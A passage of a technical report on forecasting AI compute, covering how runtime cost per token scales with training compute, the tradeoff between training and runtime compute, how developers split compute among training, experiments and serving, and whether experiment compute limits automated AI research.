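In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. This adds to training compute without making the model larger. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and learning from it takes another 6N, so if the model generates and learns from G tokens, the training cluster can afterwards process

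3D + 4G tokens

in the time that all the training took. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the earlier training on text, a token costs 29% less than the rule predicts from the total. The exponent falls towards zero if developers spend most additional compute this way. (The model may also learn to reason at greater length, which raises the number of tokens per task.)

Something similar may explain a mismatch between Davidson's estimates of training and runtime compute. The rule implies that a model trained with 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's best guess for AGI, would need 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP per token. Davidson's default of 10^16 FLOP/s per AGI would then produce only one token every 18 seconds. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if AGI has to train on long tasks, where the model may think for up to months before it learns from the result. Such training can use enormous amounts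 of compute without increasing the compute needed to run the model.

A shortage of text could instead raise the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion training tokens. If developers can't find or generate that much text and put the extra compute into larger models anyway, N grows in proportion to C and the exponent approaches one. However, they have good reason to use the extra compute for reinforcement learning instead.

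### What a modeller should use instead

So far, compute per token seems to have risen much more slowly than the rule predicts. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and needs 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. GPT-4 took 67 times as much compute to train, so the rule predicts eight times as much compute per token, but the unofficial figures above show hardly any change. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which would fit the rule only if GPT-5 had taken less compute to train than GPT-4.

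Some of this was a one-off correction. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, so it needed an unusually large amount of compute to run for a model with its training compute. Three models, two of them with unconfirmed sizes, are also too few to establish a trend.

For a model that already exists, a modeller doesn't need the rule. It is better to start from the parameters the model uses per token and add the cost of a typical context, or to use measured output from real hardware. For a future model, a reasonable formula is

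future FLOP per token = current FLOP per token × (future training compute ÷ current training compute)^a

with a between 0 and 0.5. Values near 0.5 suit a forecast in which developers mostly train larger models on more text, using designs like today's. Values near 0 suit one in which they put most new compute into reinforcement learning or keep finding ways to make models cheaper to run. A value estimated from past models already includes past improvements in algorithms, so a modeller who uses one shouldn't also reduce the cost for the same kind of progress.

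*GATE* ties runtime compute to the difficulty of the task instead of using the square-root rule. On its default settings, tenfold more training compute lets AI do another 15% of tasks, and the hardest of these takes about 22 times as much compute per worker as the hardest task AI could do before. The square-root rule would raise compute per token by a factor of only 3.2. But in *GATE*, more training never raises the compute needed for tasks AI could already do. This is reasonable for an economy that can keep using smaller models for easier work, and a forecast that applies the newest model's runtime compute to every task will undercount digital workers.

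The choice of exponent can change a forecast tenfold. In this report's first example, a company with 10^25 FLOP a day ran 10 million digital workers at 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the company replaced its model with one that took a hundred times as much compute to train, the same chips could still run 10 million workers with an exponent of 0, but only 1 million with an exponent of 0.5. Both figures assume that the new model still uses 4 million tokens per workday, though a more capable model might need fewer for the same work.

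## Trading training compute against runtime compute

A developer whose model isn't good enough at a task can train a better one or let the existing one work for longer. Within limits, a model with less training can match a better-trained one by using more runtime compute. The runtime compute a task needs therefore depends on how well trained the model is, and it is highest when AI first becomes able to do the task. If that early requirement is very high, there will be few digital workers at first.

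### Ways to use more compute at runtime

A model can reason for longer before it answers. Writing out intermediate steps helps it break a problem into parts and catch some of its own mistakes. It can also search, looking ahead through possible continuations and backing up from bad ones, as chess programs do.

Repeated sampling is simpler: the model attempts the problem many times, and a checker picks out a correct answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance that n attempts produce at least one correct answer is

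1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, while a better-trained model that succeeds on 10% needs 29.

Developers can also use more compute in training to save compute at runtime. One way, described in the previous section, is to train a smaller model on more text. Pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, also reduces the compute needed to run a model.

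The tradeoff between training compute and runtime compute concerns how much runtime compute different models need to do the same work at the same quality. Using more tokens on a longer task isn't necessarily an example of it. An agent may use ten times as many tokens because it has ten times as much work to do, just as a person would need ten times as many hours.

### The tradeoff exponent

The simplest way to write the tradeoff is as a power law. If R is the runtime requirement and C is training compute, then

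R is proportional to 1 / C^e

so ten times more training cuts the runtime requirement by a factor of 10^e. With an exponent of 1, it falls tenfold. With an exponent of 2, it falls a hundredfold.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives an example in which the exponent is 1. A developer spends 10^26 FLOP on training a model and 10^26 on running it. To double output, the developer can either run twice as many copies or double the training compute, which produces a model that needs half as much runtime compute to do the same work. Either way, the total rises to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Doubling both would quadruple output, because every copy benefits from the better training.

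Many sources instead report how much training a given increase in runtime compute can replace, which depends on 1/e. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times more runtime compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training on text. That corresponds to an exponent e between 1 and 2. A high exponent means extra training saves a lot of runtime compute, but it also makes runtime compute a poor replacement for training.

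### Experiments up to 2024

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the tradeoff with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move. The game was Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained players with different amounts of compute on boards of several sizes and varied how much they searched. A player trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, an exponent of about 1.2. This held until the player was barely searching and had no more search to cut.

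In a 2023 review for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson compared five techniques: changing the size of the model, search, pruning, repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute. The price is somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Some of their estimates, with Jones's result for comparison, convert into exponents as follows:

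| Method | Increase in training compute | Reduction in runtime compute | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex (Jones) | 10 times | 15 times | 1.2 |
| Repeated sampling by AlphaCode, a programming model | 10 times | 32 times | 1.5 |
| Repeated sampling where answers are cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 2 |
| Smaller language models trained on more text | 100 times | 10 times | 0.5 |

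The tradeoff between training and runtime compute can vary widely over the range that a single exponent covers. In the previous section's example from Sardana and colleagues, 29% more training cut the compute per token by 55%, an exponent of about 3. The average exponent over a hundredfold increase in training is much lower, because later savings require much more additional training than the first ones.

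Combining techniques helps less than their separate savings suggest. For example, pruning a model and training a smaller one both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer who has done one gains less from the other. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude on most tasks.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested the tradeoff on competition mathematics. They gave one of Google's PaLM 2 models extra runtime compute to revise its answers or to search with the help of a second model that scored each step. Choosing the method by each problem's difficulty worked as well as plain repeated sampling while using about a quarter of the compute. On easy and medium problems, the model could beat one about 14 times larger for the same total compute, as long as it didn't have to answer too many questions. On the hardest problems, the larger model was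 the better use of compute.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through long chains of reasoning, and reported that the model's scores on a mathematics competition improved both with more of this training and with more runtime compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that reasoning models performed as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. This comparison doesn't give a clean exponent for the tradeoff, because reasoning models differ from ordinary models in how they are trained as well as in how long they run.

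### Measurements from 2026

Ruiloba Portilla compared many models' benchmark scores with their training compute and the number of tokens they used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but its token counts differ by only 14 times, so the exponent relating tokens to training compute is about 1.2.

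This evidence is weaker than Jones's experiment because it averages the best models in each group, which came from different developers at different times. If the models with more training compute were also newer, part of the difference comes from better algorithms or data.

Two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, allow a fairer comparison. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger model, which scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model also gained about five times as much from each additional token. But on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. This may be because the customer service problems were easy enough for the smaller model to make progress on, while the SciCode problems were often too hard for it. If so, extra runtime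 compute would be least able to replace training compute on the hardest tasks.

Returns to using more tokens flattened in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. In most periods, the runs that used the most tokens didn't get the highest scores. Scores have generally peaked at higher token counts over time, so newer models can make use of longer reasoning, but the gain from each extra token shows no consistent trend.

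Returns also flatten for agents on long tasks. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents solved less than a sixth as many tasks per dollar after the first hour as during it. In METR's training contest, even the best agents fell behind human researchers at larger budgets. These results don't provide an exponent, because neither test varied training compute while holding everything else fixed.

### Fewer tokens, but more compute for each

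More training can make each token more expensive, as the square-root rule predicts, and still make the finished work cheaper. A better-trained model may need fewer steps and fewer attempts. Suppose FLOP per token rises as training compute to the power a, while the number of tokens needed falls as training compute to the power b. The exponent for runtime compute is then

e = b − a

The GPQA Diamond result gives a b of about 1.2. If a is 0.5, as the square-root rule implies, e is about 0.7, so ten times more training cuts runtime compute by a factor of 4.5 instead of 14. But a can be much lower. The larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so nine times more training raised the arithmetic per token by only about 42%.

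Suppose the company from the earlier examples, which runs 10 million digital workers on 10^25 FLOP a day, trains a successor to its model with ten times the compute, and the square-root rule holds:

| | FLOP per token | Tokens per workday | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.5 × 10^11 | 4 million | 10 million |
| New model, hard work | 7.9 × 10^11 | 280,000 | 45 million |
| New model, easy work | 7.9 × 10^11 | 4 million | 3.2 million |

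The successor's tokens are more expensive, but it uses so many fewer of them on hard tasks that the savings far outweigh the higher price. The old model wasted most of its tokens on those tasks through failed attempts and long detours. It wasted few on easy tasks, so the company should keep using it for those and apply the tradeoff only to tasks near the limit of what the old model could do.

### The tradeoff in *GATE*

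*GATE* describes how far runtime compute can extend a model's abilities with

effective capability = C × ι^(1/m)

where C is the compute of the largest training run, ι is the factor by which runtime compute rises above its minimum, and m is the tradeoff exponent e. The default m is 2, and ι can't exceed 100,000. Runtime compute can therefore stand in for at most 10^2.5, or about 316, times more training. At the default 15 percentage points of automation per tenfold increase in training, that lets AI do up to another 37.5% of tasks.

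Those extra tasks are expensive. If a task normally requires training compute T_i, a smaller model needs

R_i = minimum requirement × (T_i / C)^m

For a model with more training than the task requires, R_i stays at the minimum. Consider the task that is harder than 70% of all tasks. On the default settings, it normally requires 10^34.5 FLOP of training, and a worker then needs at least 2 × 10^21 FLOP a year. If the economy could devote 10^32 FLOP a year to running this one task, the number of digital workers would be:

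| Largest training run (FLOP) | Runtime compute relative to the minimum | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^32 | Task not possible | 0 |
| 10^32 | 100,000 times | 500,000 |
| 10^33 | 1,000 times | 50 million |
| 10^34 | 10 times | 5 billion |
| 10^34.5 or more | 1 time | 50 billion |

The task becomes possible with 2.5 orders of magnitude less training compute, but only half a million digital workers can do it at first. Each tenfold increase in training compute then multiplies their number by 100, even with no new chips to run them, until the runtime compute requirement reaches its minimum.

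The limit of 100,000 is generous for most tasks. Epoch AI based it on Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that runtime compute could usefully rise by two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task. It took four as typical, then added one because *GATE* measures runtime compute from a model that has already had extra training to reduce the compute needed to run it. But the top of that range came from tasks whose answers are easy to check, and *GATE* notes that combining techniques rarely shifts more than a few orders of magnitude. If the limit were 1,000, extra runtime compute would add 22.5 percentage points of automation instead of 37.5.

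### The tradeoff in Davidson's model

Davidson's model includes the possibility that enormous amounts of runtime compute could bring full automation sooner. This is one of several reasons its median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's biological anchors report.

An earlier draft of the takeoff speed report had the tradeoff switched off. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that the results were very sensitive to the tradeoff and that developers would almost certainly use it. The draft had suggested that experiments supported a tradeoff over "at least a few OOMs" (orders of magnitude) and that theory seemed to let it continue indefinitely. The reviewer disagreed about the theory because one version of the tradeoff they had analysed stopped at about three orders of magnitude.

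By Davidson's figures, when the world could train AGI with 10^36 FLOP, it could run about 10 trillion copies. That is a thousand times the 10 billion that *Takeoff speeds report* suggests as a point at which AI's collective cognitive ability would significantly exceed humanity's. If developers instead stopped at 10^35 FLOP, when the world had a tenth as much runtime compute, an exponent of 2 would mean each AGI needed 100 times as much compute to run. The world could still run 10 billion of them. Davidson expected human investment alone to increase the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year, so AGI would arrive around two years earlier.

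### Why the first digital workers may be few

The previous section's estimates of an AI workforce are based on how many copies of a model its training cluster could run. They usually assume that each copy works at roughly human speed without much wasted effort. If a model reaches expert performance only by reasoning at enormous length or making many attempts, the same cluster can do far less expert work.

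Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Earlier estimates had implied tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents when AI first outperformed top human experts. Greenblatt instead supposed that such an AI would at first cost ten times as much as an expert. The calculation goes as follows:

1. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples each year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years.
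2. An expert costs $300 an hour, so an hour of equivalent AI work costs $3,000. The compute budget then buys 5,000 hours of expert work every hour.
3. AI can work about four times as many hours a week as a person, which makes the total equivalent to 20,000 experts.

The tenfold cost is an assumption. If the AI cost the same as an expert, the estimate would be 200,000 instead of 20,000. Although 20,000 is small compared with the earlier estimates, it is about twice the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories, and that many top experts could still speed up AI research a great deal. But the calculation assumes the company spends its whole compute budget on running them, leaving none for experiments or customers.

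Few firms would replace an expert they could hire with an AI that cost ten times as much. Greenblatt points out that a company might do better to use less runtime compute per task, accept weaker work and complete more of it. The expensive version would make most sense where a small improvement in quality is worth a lot, or where the company can't hire enough experts. AI developers could also use it internally before they had enough compute to offer it to the public.

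Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, likewise argues that the first human-level models would have less impact if developers reached that level by using more runtime compute in deployment. Ord distinguishes this from using runtime compute during training, where a developer can have a model reason at length, select its best work and train the next model to produce similar answers directly. Most of the long reasoning then happens only once, during training, and the improved model may be cheap to run. Ruiloba Portilla finds conditions favourable for this, since models are getting smaller relative to their training and cheaper to run, but can't tell from public data how far developers have taken it.

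The cost of a given capability tends to fall quickly, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the shortage would last. Greenblatt estimates that after a year and a half, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini offered roughly the same overall ability as GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the cost. That is about a 20-fold drop each year, though Greenblatt chose the example because it was striking. The decline could be faster for a capability that initially relies on inefficient reasoning, and faster still if AI speeds up AI research.

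If costs fall 20-fold a year, going from 20,000 expert-equivalents to a million on the same budget would take about 16 months. If they fall 50-fold a year, it would take 12. Greenblatt also suggested that the shortage might last three months or less, but reaching a million would then require costs to fall 50-fold within those three months. The shortage could be that short only if research accelerates enormously or if a much smaller workforce already counts as plentiful.

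A short period of scarcity could still affect takeoff. By the time expert-level AI is cheap, a developer may be able to use the same methods to run a few much more capable systems at high cost. Greenblatt therefore expects abundant expert labour and scarce superhuman labour to arrive together. A model that uses one average runtime requirement for all AI work would leave out this difference in quality.

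### Extrapolating too far

A power law has no built-in limit, so it is easy to apply its exponent far outside the tested range. With an exponent of 1.2, as on GPQA Diamond, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^27. But that exponent came from models only one order of magnitude apart in training compute, and scores in the same data flatten as token use rises. At some point more reasoning stops helping, and no amount of runtime compute is enough for the task. A modeller should therefore set a maximum for the tradeoff as well as an exponent, with a lower maximum for tasks on which extra attempts rarely succeed.

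The same caution applies to very large training runs. However much a model is trained, it still needs enough tokens to read the instructions and write the result. Once a model makes few mistakes and reasons concisely, extra training mostly adds new abilities, and the exponent for older tasks approaches zero.

### Assuming that answers are cheap to check

Repeated sampling works best when a computer can recognise a correct answer with little compute. Automated tests can check a program, and software can check a formal proof. Most office work has no equivalent test, and even occasional mistakes by a checker limit what more attempts can achieve.

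Suppose a model is right 1% of the time and the checker accepts every correct answer, but also a share f of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If p is 1% and a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer has about a 50% chance of being right. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, that chance falls to 17%. Making a million attempts instead of a hundred produces more accepted answers, but the share that are right stays the same.

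One method that needs no separate checker is to take the most common answer across the model's attempts, but this fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If people do the checking instead, their time becomes the main cost. An expert who takes ten minutes to assess each of 100 draft reports spends almost 17 hours choosing one, which may be longer than it would have taken to write the report.

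## Dividing compute between training, experiments and runtime

Only the chips that run models can supply digital workers. From 2024 to mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used about a third to a half of their compute to run models for customers, and most of the rest for research and training. A modeller can use these observed shares, calculate the best ones or assume how they will change. The choice is harder for automated AI research, because digital researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves.

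### The split that gives the most workers

Let C be all the compute that a developer will spend on a model over its life, and T the part that goes into training. The remaining C − T runs the model. If the runtime requirement falls with training as T^(−e), the number of digital workers is proportional to

(C − T) × T^e

Raising T by 1% increases the second factor by about e%. It also takes compute away from running the model, which lowers the first factor by about T/(C − T)%. The number of workers peaks where these two effects cancel, at T = e × (C − T), so

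runtime share = 1 / (1 + e)

Runtime should get half the compute if e is 1, and two-thirds if e is 0.5. The formula also shows how much a developer loses by choosing a different split:

| Exponent e | Best runtime share | Workers with 20% on runtime | With 50% | With 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 46% of maximum | 92% | 93% |
| 1 | 50% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| 2 | 33% | 86% | 84% | 22% |

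Most measured exponents lie between 0.5 and 2, and an equal split gives at least 84% of the maximum anywhere in that range. The largest loss in the table comes from allocating 80% of compute to runtime when more training would have greatly reduced the compute needed to run each worker.

The formula works for chip-hours and dollars as well as for FLOP. Chips usually run closer to their theoretical speed when training a model than when running it. If that gap is constant, it lowers the number of workers at every split but doesn't change which split is best.

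### Erdil's argument for similar budgets

Writing for Epoch AI in 2024, Ege Erdil argued that AI companies should use similar amounts of compute for training models and running them. Erdil started from figures suggesting that they already did, apparently by coincidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on around 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, so the two totals were about the same.

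Erdil argued that any large imbalance between training and runtime compute wastes money. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running the model. If using ten times as much training compute cuts the runtime requirement tenfold, the company can serve the same users just as well with 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

Erdil got the same split by minimising the cost of a fixed amount of work, whereas the formula above maximises the work done at a fixed cost. In Erdil's notation, β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of runtime compute, and runtime should get β/(α + β) of the total. Since e is α/β, this equals 1/(1 + e). One budget would be more than ten times the other only if e were below 0.1 or above 10.

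The argument works as long as the tradeoff holds near the split the company has chosen. Erdil thought the argument would most likely fail if developers used up the known ways of saving runtime compute. The exponent would then approach zero, and nearly all further spending should go to running models.

Conversely, the formula can give too small a training budget when a model can't yet do the work. It counts only the benefit of reducing the compute needed to run each worker, but developers also train models to do new tasks.

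### Service life, rivals, experiments and internal use

A longer service life justifies more training, but it needn't change the shares of compute that go to training and runtime. Suppose e is 1 and a company must do a fixed amount of work each day. If it expects to use the model for four times as long, it should train it with twice as much compute. Each day's work then takes half as much runtime compute, so total runtime compute over the model's life also doubles.

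If a developer misjudges how long a model will stay in service, the actual split between training and runtime will differ from the plan. Suppose it plans to spend 50 units on training and 50 on running the model, but a rival's release takes its customers a quarter of the way through. It will have spent 12.5 units on running the model, which is 20% of the total. Main models can have short lives. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* dates GPT-5's from August to December 2025. Competition may also lead developers to spend more compute on training than the formula implies, if customers leave for models that are only slightly better.

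Experiments add a third use of compute. If experiment compute X lowers the runtime requirement as X^(−f), the best shares are

- runtime: 1 / (1 + e + f)
- training: e / (1 + e + f)
- experiments: f / (1 + e + f)

With e at 1 and f at 0.5, runtime and training should each get 40% and experiments 20%. But f is much harder to estimate than e, because one experiment can improve many later models or none. This version also leaves out any improvement that experiments make to models after the current one.

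AI companies use some of their models mainly for their own work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of employees using its coding agent Codex regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents at once. This work uses runtime compute by any technical definition, though a company may well record it as research spending. A modeller who counts only the compute that serves customers would miss this labour, which may matter most for takeoff because it speeds up AI research.

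### How takeoff models choose the shares

Davidson's assumed shares are easy to inspect and change, but they don't respond if training becomes a better or worse substitute for runtime compute.

In GATE the shares do respond, because its planner optimises them. With the default tradeoff exponent of 2, the simple formula would give runtime a third of the compute, but the planner has an extra reason to train, since larger training runs let AI do more tasks. The planner acts for the whole economy and has no rivals, so GATE can't show how competition distorts the split.

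AI 2027 instead assigns shares to fit its scenario of a leading company that automates its own research:

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
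| Monitoring other models | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The company's fleet grows from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents to 15 million over this period. The number of chips serving customers grows about 24-fold, although their share of the fleet falls by more than half. The share that runs AI researchers stops at 6% because, in the forecast, research labour is plentiful by then and experiment compute is scarce.

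The runtime share in this forecast depends on what counts as runtime. Customers, AI researchers and monitoring take 23% of compute in late 2027. Generating training data also involves running models, and including it would raise the share to 45%. But that data is used to improve models, so generating it belongs with training if the aim is to count workers. Monitoring doesn't add workers either, unless people would otherwise do the checking.

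AI 2027 describes these shares as a best guess. Its 30% for customers in 2025 is well below later estimates for OpenAI. Its 4% for experiments in 2024 also looks low, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute that year went to research and experiments instead of final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of that gap, because AI 2027's training share can include runs that never led to a release.

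### What developers actually spend

Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports and, most recently, Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public:

| Developer | Period | Share spent on running models for customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about 31% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 44% to about half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 40% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | less than a third |

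Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on running models in 2024. If more than half of the $4 billion for training and research went to experiments, they were OpenAI's largest use of compute that year, ahead of running models. A two-way split between training and runtime would leave experiments out.

In its 2025 estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce, Epoch AI put about 44% of compute toward running models. In September 2026, it described OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between R&D and running models. Taken literally in the simple formula, these shares would imply an exponent of 1.0 to 1.3. That range is close to several of the measured values, but it only weakly supports the formula because so much of the R&D compute went to experiments.

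These shares also leave out OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that including them might add around 25% to OpenAI's total compute. All of that would be runtime compute, so the runtime share would rise from 44% to about 55%.

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running models, according to figures that Epoch AI took from news reports and a projected profit margin. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

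That means the runtime compute for serving customers cost under $3 billion, or less than 19 cents per dollar of the $16.3 billion in revenue, compared with about 60 cents in 2025. The two years' figures come from different kinds of sources, but the change is large enough to show that revenue is a poor guide to how much compute goes to running models.

A company's split of dollars or chips can also differ from its split of operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of theoretical speed when training on text but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of text generation. For running models, Epoch AI assumed 5–30%. If training achieved 25% and running achieved 15%, a company that split its chips equally between the two would do 37.5% of its operations at runtime. A modeller who has an estimate of the share of chips used for each activity should therefore apply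 it to the number of chips before discounting for utilisation.

The largest AI developers use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them, and its median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI: 0.62 million

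The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use their chips for other products. DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million of them were operating. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the operating total, and that all five developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

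Applying OpenAI's 44% to the world's chips would therefore not give the number that currently run language models. It could estimate how many might run them one day, but only if digital workers became valuable enough for their operators to outbid the chips' present users.

### Digital researchers and their experiments

Automated AI research also needs compute for experiments, because most ideas for improving AI need testing. A digital researcher might propose a new training method in minutes and then wait days for the chips to test it. Running more researchers on the same fleet produces more ideas but leaves fewer chips for testing.

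How a company should divide its chips depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

F = [γ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X is experiment compute, L is the number of human and digital researchers, and γ sets the weight on experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is now between researchers and experiments. If σ is above one, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of experiments, perhaps by designing smaller tests and choosing them better.

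The effect is easiest to see with experiment compute fixed. If γ is one half and the two inputs start out equal, more researchers would multiply research effort by:

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the researchers | A hundred times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

The elasticity also determines how a company should divide its compute when digital researchers need less of it to run. Suppose a company splits its compute equally between researchers and experiments, and the compute needed per researcher then falls tenfold. If σ is 0.5, experiments should get about 76% of the compute, since they are now the scarcer input. If σ is 2.58, they should get less than 3%. AI 2027 implicitly assumes a low elasticity, because the company in its scenario goes from using 1.5 times as much compute on experiments as on AI researchers in 2026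 to nearly six times as much in late 2027.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have greatly increased compute per researcher.

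The first estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that researchers can replace experiment compute quite easily. The second is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiment compute at all.

The estimates disagree because they measure experiments differently. The first counts raw compute, which became cheaper. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This suggests that they were substituting experiments for people if experiments became cheaper, or that they couldn't do without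 experiments if the price rose.

The right measure depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. The second method can allow for some prediction. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. This doesn't change the estimated elasticity as long as reliable tests stay at the same fraction of the largest model's size. Digital researchers could loosen the limit on experiments if they learned to predict from much smaller tests than people can.

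The data can't settle the question. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption effectively holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is not strong evidence for that version.

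The first estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call this result qualitatively similar, although the original estimate was above one and this one is below it. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

The value of one matters because Whitfill and Wu ask whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Let φ measure how past progress affects the next discovery, with values above one meaning that proportional improvements get easier to find, and let λ measure how well research effort works in parallel. The condition for an explosion is

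- φ > 1 if σ is below one
- φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 if σ is exactly one
- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above one

If σ is below one, experiments eventually limit research no matter how many digital researchers there are. An explosion would then require discoveries to get easier so quickly that even a fixed team of people could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, but they think the condition for an explosion when σ is above one could be met.

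The sharp boundary at σ = 1 describes long-run behaviour. With equal weights, research effort could still rise about 300-fold before reaching its ceiling if σ is 0.89, enough for a great deal of progress, but would hardly rise at all if σ is near zero. A takeoff forecast therefore depends more on how far σ is from one than on which side of one it falls.

Work from 2026 has not resolved the disagreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, and either could limit progress. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute among research uses to future work, so the model can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that software progress alone couldn't cause an explosion if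 experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, while AI 2027's 6% share for running digital researchers would be about 105,000. Using half the fleet would give over eight times as many researchers, but the company would have to stop serving customers. AI 2027's 35% share for experiments would take another 610,000 chips, or nearly six for every chip running a researcher. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, using those experiment chips to run more researchers instead would slow the research down.

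## How fast the stock of digital workers can grow

The number of digital workers can grow when companies spend more on chips, each dollar buys more compute, or each unit of compute does more work. These gains multiply. Recent figures imply that the world's digital workforce could be growing about 7.5-fold a year at a fixed quality of work, with better software contributing slightly more than half of that growth. The software figure is the least certain of the three, and whether AI research could keep accelerating without new chips depends largely on it.

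### Three factors that multiply

If a constant share of chips runs workers, then

**digital workers = E × H × W**

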